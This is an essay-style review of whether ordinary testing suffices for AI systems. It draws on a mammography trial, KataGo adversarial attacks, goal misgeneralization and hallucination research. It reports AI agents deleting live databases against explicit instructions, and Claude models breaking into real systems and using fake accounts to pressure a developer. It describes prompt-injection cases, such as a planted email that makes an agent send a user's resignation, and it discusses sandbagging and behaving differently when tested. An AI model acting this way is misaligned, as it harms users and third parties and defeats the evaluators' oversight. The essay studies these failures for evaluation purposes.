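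The agents' explanations don't settle what went wrong. Replit's agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error of judgement", and Crane's title refers to a written confession. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, advise scepticism about plausible explanations from AI systems. They compare these to the explanations given by patients whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. In experiments, the left half confidently gave false reasons for what the right half had done. Logs of commands and permissions are better evidence, but they don't establish whether ignoring an explicit instruction counts as incompetence.

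Engineers could have found most of the faults in the surrounding systems without running an AI agent. In a few minutes, someone at PocketOS could have created an empty volume, deleted it with the token and tried to restore it from backup, a test that would have failed.

### Testing the whole system in use

A defender of ordinary testing can reply that all these failures came from testing too little of the system. Nobody in these cases was trying to defeat a safeguard. The developers or customers had tested only the model, when they should have tested it together with its users, sources of information and permissions. Testing all of these together is more work, but it is still ordinary testing.

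Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that it can work. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI software. The software estimated the risk of cancer in each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

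The researchers were therefore testing a way of working, including how the radiologists responded to the software's advice. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

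The trial's researchers also looked for failures that would take time to appear. A missed tumour may go undetected until the woman notices a lump, so they followed the participants for two years and counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the researchers can't conclude that AI support reduced these cancers, but any increase was probably below the 20% limit they had set in advance.

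Even this result applies only to the software, equipment and procedures in the trial. Kristina Lång, who led it, says getting started is easy, since in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so. The example of the retinal cameras is a reason for each new region to check its own results too, particularly if it uses a type of mammography machine that the trial didn't include.

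Time is a bigger obstacle for general-purpose AI. The trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. That delay is acceptable for software that does one stable task. But developers release new versions of language models every few months, and the three models in the Oxford trial were out of date by the time it was published. A hospital could shorten the process by running smaller trials on each new version and watching for problems after release, but it would be more likely to miss rare or slow failures. It could also keep using an older version that has passed a full trial.

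A trial also needs an outcome that someone can count. Doctors eventually find out which women had cancer, but success is much harder to define for an assistant that answers any question from anyone.

### The normal accidents argument

Even a company that tests its whole system for a long time will see only the combinations of events that occur during the test. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that in certain systems, an unforeseen combination will eventually cause an accident, however well people design and run them.

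Williams and Yampolskiy, who apply the theory to AI, explain that such systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways the operators can't follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly spreads to others. People in a loosely coupled organisation such as a university usually have time to sort out a confusing problem like a misfiled form, but the operators of a nuclear reactor may not.

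During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag hid the lights that would have shown operators an important valve was closed. Two pressure gauges also gave conflicting readings. An inspector could have checked the lights, the valve and the tag separately and found nothing wrong with any of them.

Williams and Yampolskiy give another example from adaptive controllers, devices that keep a machine steady and adjust themselves as they learn how it responds. Some worked well for a long time, then suddenly made the machine swing back and forth before settling down again. During the long calm period, so little changed that the controller received too little information to keep its estimates accurate, and they drifted until it lost control. The swings supplied fresh information, and it recovered. Because this happened only when the controller was running a real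 machine, designers could not predict it from earlier work.

The PocketOS deletion supports the claim that testing parts separately is not enough, but not Perrow's stronger claim that some accidents are unavoidable. The token was valid, the delete command worked as intended, and the backups existed, so each part would have passed its own test. Anyone who had tried the parts together would have found the problem in minutes.

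The stronger claim depends on the number of combinations. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three:

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700

If each group can interact in several ways, nobody can test every interaction. Most will be harmless, but testers can't know in advance which ones to skip. An AI agent makes this harder because it can create connections that no designer planned. For example, Cursor's agent used a token it had found on the computer to reach the production system from the staging environment.

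Perrow also thought that complexity requires local staff who can decide for themselves when something odd happens, while tight coupling requires central control so that everyone acts together. He doubted that an organisation could have both.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers, reply that some organisations have run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these organisations let local staff make decisions but train everyone in the same priorities and procedures. They also put safety first, keep backups for important parts, practise emergencies in simulation and encourage people to report problems while they are still small.

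Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, reconciled the two views by considering time. They used a common model that treats safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The holes move, and an accident happens when they line up. They will line up eventually, but that may take longer than the life of the system, in which case it hardly matters that an accident was inevitable.

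Accidents come sooner if people become careless. Staff who have gone years without an accident gradually depart from written procedures to save effort, which researchers call practical drift. Little seems to go wrong until an emergency requires everyone to act together and they find that they no longer work the way the plan assumes. The same could happen with an AI system that performs well. Radiologists might come to trust its markings too readily, or programmers might give an agent wider permissions because asking for approval is tedious. A trial from the first year would then no longer reflect how people use the system, so an organisation that relies on whole-system tests has to repeat them even if the software stays the same.

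Adding safety equipment can cause new failures, because each new part interacts with the rest of the system. The gauges at Three Mile Island were meant to inform the operators but confused them. Williams and Yampolskiy make the same point about tools that explain an AI system's errors, since a wrong explanation may delay the repair more than no explanation would. A shield that checks an agent's actions is worth having if it prevents more accidents than it causes, and developers can test this only with the shield in place.

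Loosening the coupling avoids much of this difficulty because it works even for accidents that nobody foresaw. Railway's 48-hour delay works without anyone knowing why an agent might delete a database, and so does keeping backups on separate storage. Such measures matter more with AI agents than with people. High-reliability organisations depend on staff who notice trouble and step in, but nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's data. These measures can't help when the harm is immediate and permanent, as with a wrong injection.

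## Is ordinary testing enough when someone is looking for the system's weak points?

Nobody was trying to make the agents at Replit and PocketOS delete anything. An attacker would have looked for conditions in which they fail and then created those conditions. A test that measures how often a system fails by chance doesn't show how often it would fail against an attacker.

### Average and worst cases

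Let f(x) be the chance that a system fails in situation x. Average-case performance depends on the mean of f, weighted by how often each situation arises in normal use. Worst-case performance depends on the highest value of f in any situation.

Suppose an email assistant always fails on one kind of message, which makes up one message in 100,000, and handles every other kind correctly. A tester who tries 10,000 random messages has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who knows about the weakness can send only that kind of message, and the assistant will fail every time.

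Testers can search for weak points too. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this with two kinds of simulated agent, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for the researchers to learn from its falls. Versions from earlier in training had fallen much more often, so the researchers used those falls to train a neural network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They then drew many starting positions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

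A targeted search for failures needed 33 attempts to find one in the typical humanoid agent, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the driving agent, it needed five attempts instead of 1,000. A random tester would have needed more attempts than the humanoid agent made in its entire training to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

A search can also help to estimate the failure rate. Because the testers choose hard situations on purpose, they have to adjust the count:

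estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (w × c)

In this formula, n is the number of attempts, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The weight w is how often a situation arises in normal use divided by how often the testers chose it. If they test a starting position 100 times as often as it occurs in normal use, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. For the humanoid agent, this method needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

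The agent could have encountered any of the starting positions in normal use, so this kind of search finds ordinary mistakes as well as weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The search works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one.

Random faults can also be much milder than deliberate ones. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes experiments in which an adversary removed some of the moves available to game-playing agents. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The Princeton study of agent reliability injected its tool failures at random, so the agents' fairly good results are weak evidence of how they would handle deliberate sabotage.

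### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many it explores, measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

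In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not inspect the network's weights.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked this by forbidding early passes, the adversary lost every game. They then trained a new adversary, which exploited a different weakness.

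The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

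*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) relays a possible explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. The network may have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. A player has to count the empty points next to a group, because the opponent captures a group that has none left. A method that follows a chain of stones and adds up these points would go round a ring and count the same points again, making the ring look far safer than it is. Large rings are rare in normal games, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method.

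The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, a search that can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on a public server, then won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, though it had never trained against it. An attacker might therefore develop an attack against a public system and then use it on a private one.

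Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but ordinary play had not shown how easily it could lose. Go programmers had noticed that such programs misjudged ring-shaped groups, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this. KataGo was superhuman on average but incompetent in one rare kind of position, which novices can easily learn to handle.

### New defences, new attacks

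In December 2022, Wu began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a defended version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against defended versions, and it began to win again.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary beat each version by attacking a ring.

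| Version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the amount of search and the effort spent on each attack varied. But every defence failed against a new attack. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

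The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, beat it 81% of the time when it searched with 512 visits per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one known attack took little computing power, but finding attacks to train against took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

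Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but some evidence suggests that other systems have similar problems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks on its weakest point by 96%, but a new attacker found another weak point. The network's accuracy on normal data also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%.

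In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-playing agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. This result comes from only one training run per defence, but it suggests that normal play can be a poor guide to which agent is harder to exploit.

Both Go teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made fighting-game agents harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well.

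### Instructions hidden in data

Language-model assistants have a weakness that takes much less effort to exploit than KataGo's. An assistant receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Suppose a recruiter asks it to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling it to approve the application. The assistant may follow that line as if it came from the recruiter. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

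Without an attacker, the same confusion might do little harm. An assistant summarising a manual might occasionally carry out one of the steps, and the user would correct the mistake. But an attacker chooses the text, and so can choose what the assistant does with its access to email, files or payments.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent it by passing the form's contents to the database separately from the real commands, so that the database never runs the contents. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give priority to genuine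 instructions, or mark which text is data, but this only makes attacks less likely to work. Filters that block known phrases are weak, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

Developers have reached a similar view. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages and email and act for the user. Fortune (2025) reports that outside researchers manipulated the agent soon after Atlas launched, using a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

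OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker tries each idea in a simulation, receives a record of how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack. It found strategies that the company's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

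OpenAI trains the agent to resist these attacks and then looks for new ones, much as Tseng and colleagues did over nine rounds. Unlike outside attackers, the company can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage. The Go results suggest that such training will make attacks harder but won't end them.

David C therefore advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do. Under one suggested rule, an assistant reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, it should not be able to make payments while it reads a stranger's email. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since the model may be confused. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

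### Do defences against attackers also prevent mistakes?

Shah and colleagues argue that where developers must defend against adversaries, the same defences should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. This is true if the defence really works in the worst case, because an average can't be higher than the maximum. If the chance of a failure is below one in a million in every situation, including those an attacker would choose, it is also below one in a million on average.

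None of the Go defences achieved this, and neither David C nor OpenAI expects a complete defence against prompt injection. A defence that stops only known attacks gives no such guarantee about mistakes.

The reasoning also covers only the failures that developers defend against. Security testers check whether an attacker can make an email assistant leak documents or send money. Few attackers would bother to make it book a meeting in the wrong time zone, so security tests are unlikely to catch that mistake.

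Training a system to resist attacks can make it less accurate on normal data. The quantum-computing network made over a third more errors on such data after its retraining. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of a similar trade-off in image classifiers. These classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't see but that help to identify ordinary photographs. An attacker can change the patterns without visibly changing the picture. A classifier trained to ignore them is harder to fool but less accurate, so developers need to repeat their ordinary tests after such training.

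The claim is strongest for limits on what a system can do. A block on payments, for example, protects against both attacks and misunderstandings.

Shah and colleagues' argument depends on developers having built and tested defences against attackers wherever attackers are likely. This implies that ordinary testing is not enough in those settings.

### Systems that nobody is attacking

The case for ordinary testing is much stronger when nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. A camera that checks bottle caps in a factory sees only the caps the factory makes. Some strange pattern might fool it, but if that pattern never appears on a cap, the weakness does no harm. Looking for the weakness could take a lot of computing, since training the ring-building adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Removing it might also make the camera less accurate on real caps.

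Many AI failures involve no attacker. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. That count predates agents that browse the web and read email, and successful attacks may go unreported, so the share could be higher now.

This case for ordinary testing holds only while the setting stays closed. A hospital's bed-assignment agent may be safe from outsiders while it reads only staff records, but outsiders can reach it if the hospital lets it read emails from the public. People can also look for a weak point without meaning any harm. If airline customers discover that a certain wording gets them a larger refund, they will use it and tell others, and that wording will become far more common than it was in the airline's tests.

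Searching for failures can be worthwhile even in a closed setting if a single failure would be serious. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not show which of those was the most reliable. Using their search method, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

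## Can an evaluator tell a lack of ability from a bad aim?

KataGo lost to a weak opponent because it misjudged an unusual arrangement of stones, and nobody attributes the loss to a bad aim. Other failures can be harder to diagnose, because a system that fails may lack the skill for its task or may have the skill and use it for something else. More training on the task can fix a lack of skill, but it may only make a system with the wrong aim better at pursuing that aim. Evaluators therefore need to know which problem they have before they choose a test or a fix.

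### Two ways to fail in a new place

A robot that learned to tidy one office and is moved to another might bump into the desks and drop things, because its skills don't work in the new rooms. Or it might move around perfectly but put every contract in the bin, because loose paper in the old office was always rubbish.

Researchers use the term 2-D robustness for the idea that these failures belong to separate dimensions. The usual approach treats robustness as one quantity, how far performance falls when conditions change. In the two-dimensional approach, evaluators check separately whether a system keeps its abilities in new conditions and whether it still aims at what its developers wanted. Both robots would score badly at tidying, but the clumsy one's failure would be easy to notice, while the skilful one could throw away a whole archive.

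On this view, more robustness can be bad. If a robot will have the wrong aim in a new office, its owner would be better off if it also stopped working there. The idea is hard to apply, though, because there is no obvious way to measure ability and aim separately.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent keeping its skills but pursuing the wrong goal. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent can't memorise them. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully through the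 levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In training, reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end of the level, so no test on similar levels could have distinguished the two goals. The score alone on the new levels could also mislead, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which could be mistaken for mediocre skill at collecting coins. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

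Langosco and colleagues therefore recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a wrong goal if it reached the end without the coin. To do this, they had to guess what the goal was. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end or simply moving right, and they needed further experiments to favour moving right.

A sceptic could object that any failure fits either description. If a robot keeps hitting a wall, one can say that it is bad at walking or that it is excellent at hitting walls. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use answers this by comparing two explanations of the same behaviour:

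p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is a record of what the system did. The left side is the probability of that record if the system is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability if the system is a device with no goal. If the system earns little reward and the left side is larger on average, the system has the wrong goal. The researchers calculated both sides in a small grid world, but doing so is usually impractical for larger systems.

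Evaluators can learn more by changing the training. The agent became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. An agent that needs so little correction must already have had most of the skills. This worked less easily in a maze game, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

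Moving the coin is an ordinary robustness test, since it changes the conditions and checks whether the agent still does its task. It exposed a wrong aim because the agent did nothing to hide that aim and someone thought to move the coin.

Langosco and colleagues consider wrong goals potentially more dangerous than lost skills. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, whereas lost skills bring only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence". But the severity of an accident depends on what the system controls. An accident in a video game is harmless, but a clumsy system in charge of a chemical plant could be as dangerous as a skilful one with a slightly wrong aim.

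### Where the reason for the harm lies

Evaluators can't move a coin to test a language model's aim, but they can ask why the harm happened, which is the criterion Shah and colleagues use. Harm is misalignment if it happens for a reason that the system could in principle predict and its designers wouldn't endorse, and a mistake if the reason lies in the outside world.

It is enough that a probe could find the reason in the system's internal activity. Shah and colleagues compare such hidden reasons to a person's unconscious biases. These reasons can come from bad training data, badly chosen rewards, or flaws in the system's beliefs and goals.

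For Shah and colleagues, a system can be misaligned without lying. In one of their examples, training rewards a stock-trading system for making money and penalises it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues still count this as misalignment, because training selected for the convenient belief.

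The joke told to someone at a funeral is a mistake by this criterion. If the user had mentioned the funeral earlier in the conversation, the answer would depend on whether the model had registered it.

A model that rejects too many loan applicants from a minority group is misaligned. The bank may think the model is just bad at predicting repayment and ask for a more accurate one. If the bias comes from past decisions in the training data, a model that imitates those decisions more accurately will preserve the bias.

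Shah and colleagues' criterion applies to fabricated citations, though they don't discuss them. Suppose a legal assistant cites a court case that doesn't exist. If its internal activity contains a signal that it is unsure whether the case is real, a probe could predict the falsehood, so the fabrication counts as misalignment. There is evidence that such signals exist. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right. Citing a real case that a court overturned yesterday would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

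An agent that deletes data against instructions, as Replit's did, could be misaligned or could have made a mistake, and the command log would look the same in both cases. The deletion was misalignment if the agent recognized that the data was live and that the user had forbidden changes, and a mistake if nothing it could see distinguished the live database from a test copy.

Of these four failures, only the joke is clearly a mistake. The loan model is misaligned, and the other two may be. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may also be misalignment. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. To a customer, all of these look like a product that doesn't work very well. So when Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm, their claim covers far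 fewer failures than most people would call incompetence.

The criterion is hard to apply to a lack of ability. Shah and colleagues classify the advice to put glue on pizza as a mistake because the system failed to recognise sarcasm. But a weakness at recognising sarcasm is also a fact about the system and its training. The classification makes sense if it depends on whether the system contained the information that its advice was harmful, because a system that took the sarcasm seriously did not contain that information.

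Probes can't settle every case either. Researchers may miss a signal because they looked in the wrong place, and finding one shows that the information was present but not that it influenced what the model did.

### Why language models guess

Fabricated facts are the best-studied example of a failure that combines missing knowledge with a trained tendency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The model lacked the knowledge, but it also answered against the instruction when it could have written "I don't know".

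They trace these two parts of the failure to two stages of training. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and under certain conditions the two error rates are related roughly as follows:

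rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling true statements from false ones

A model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

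In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful, often with the goal of reducing such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of guessing right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing raises its average score even when that chance is one in 365.

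Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B guesses, and gets six right and 24 wrong. Model B ranks higher on accuracy, 76% to 70%, despite its 24 wrong answers. If graders subtracted a point for each wrong answer, Model A would score 70 and Model B 52. A guess with probability p of being right would then add p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if p were above one half.

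Human feedback can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards a model for sounding sure.

The most common kind of ordinary test helps to cause incompetence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary testing to deal with it. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help while all the main tests reward guessing. They want to change how the main tests score uncertainty, which would still be ordinary testing. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score already takes a similar approach by penalising a confident failure much more than a hesitant one.

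Better scoring won't remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Some errors do come from a lack of ability. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, though there is only one. A model that miscounts letters may be unable to detect its mistake.

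### How much incompetence is really misalignment?

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, goes further than Kalai and colleagues. It replies to people who say they don't worry about dangerous AI because AI is so bad at things. Its main example is a military drone that shoots a child wearing a hat. The drone might be unable to aim. Or it might aim perfectly but have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded.

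A drone that can't aim hits children only by chance, so improving its accuracy would make it safer, but the same improvement would make the other drone more dangerous to anyone in a hat. Shah and colleagues' recommendation to reduce mistakes by making systems more capable is sound for mistakes as they define them, but a developer who misdiagnoses a wrong goal as a lack of skill will make matters worse by following it.

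The essay classifies hallucination, sycophancy and many accidents with coding agents as misalignment, because models can admit ignorance, disagree with users and leave files alone. The argument works well for sycophancy and for guessing, where the missing behaviour is easy and the training rewarded something else. It is less convincing for coding agents. The essay acknowledges that an agent might sincerely try to do what the user wants without understanding that the user wants to keep certain files. Such a misunderstanding would be closer to incompetence.

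One reader objected in a comment that the essay stretches the word "misalignment". If any departure from ideal behaviour counts, then every software bug is misalignment, and the word no longer singles out the new danger that made it useful, a machine that behaves as if it were actively hostile. The objection also has some force against Shah and colleagues' definition, which puts a biased loan model and a scheming one in the same category.

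The more useful question when choosing a test is whether the system behaves differently because it is being tested. The drone has a wrong aim but doesn't hide it. Its developers could find this out by showing it pictures of bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Ordinary testing can find a lot of misalignment in this broad sense, as long as the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

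### Checking whether the ability was there

An evaluator can often find out whether a failing model has an ability by trying to bring it out. If a better prompt or a little extra training makes the model succeed, it probably had the ability already. The lawyer whose assistant invents cases could tell it to cite only cases it is sure of, or offer it a reward for leaving gaps. If it stops inventing cases but still cites the real ones, the problem was a tendency to guess.

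A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The low first score came from inadequate supporting software, not from a lack of ability or a bad aim.

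Success in such an experiment proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt might have worked. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. They also point out that extra training works only where people can supply good examples, so it can't bring out a skill that no person has, such as finding a kind of security flaw that is still unknown.

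The amount of extra training also matters. A model that improves after two hundred correct examples may already have had the skill, but two million examples may be enough to teach it. There is no sharp cutoff between these cases, so the experiment is most informative when very little training produces a very large improvement.

### Was the system confused?

Some behaviour that looks like a bad aim comes from false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the tests, so it did have internet access.

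Without the instructions, a log of these break-ins would look like the work of a malicious system. The instructions provide a more innocent explanation, because such a test involves breaking into simulated computers. Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. That suggests the misinformation contributed substantially to the four break-ins, although an earlier search had missed one of them.

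Confusion doesn't always fully explain a model's behavior, because the model may also have reasons to doubt what it has heard. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a software developer unconnected to the test into approving malicious code. The model had reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation.

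In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was honest confusion. They recreated the situation in simulations, watched what the model did, and separately asked it about the people involved. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases, it wasn't acting on a belief that everyone was simulated, unless its answers and its actions rested on different beliefs.

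The researchers also found that many of the model's stated reasons for thinking that the developer wasn't real were invalid. For example, it treated routine internet look-ups as evidence that the developer was part of the test. If the cause were poor reasoning, less capable models should have made such errors more often, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. Its errors also always supported continuing the attack, whereas a merely confused model should sometimes have stopped for a bad reason. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

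The method could be useful beyond this incident. An evaluator who suspects a model is confused can ask it what it believes, compare it with weaker models, and check whether its errors are all in the same direction. One weakness of the experiments is that the people in the recreated situations really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was correct, even if its stated reasons were bad.

### When the system reacts to the test

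AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in this situation. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been better at noticing the test.

Ordinary testing assumes that this second explanation never applies. A bridge behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so engineers can expect it to behave that way after the inspection. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, undermines this assumption if the model behaves differently as a result. Evaluators need a model's behaviour to stay the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance.

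A model that behaves differently when it's being tested can mislead evaluators by sandbagging, which means doing worse than it could, or by behaving better than it would in use. Sandbagging mainly threatens dangerous-capability evaluations, where a low score makes a model look safe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that many safety policies require restrictions on a model if it shows dangerous abilities in a test, so a model that hid them could escape the restrictions. In a hospital's test of its triage assistant, sandbagging would only make the assistant look worse, and the hospital would probably not use it. The hospital should worry more about an assistant that asks careful questions during the test but takes shortcuts on a busy night.

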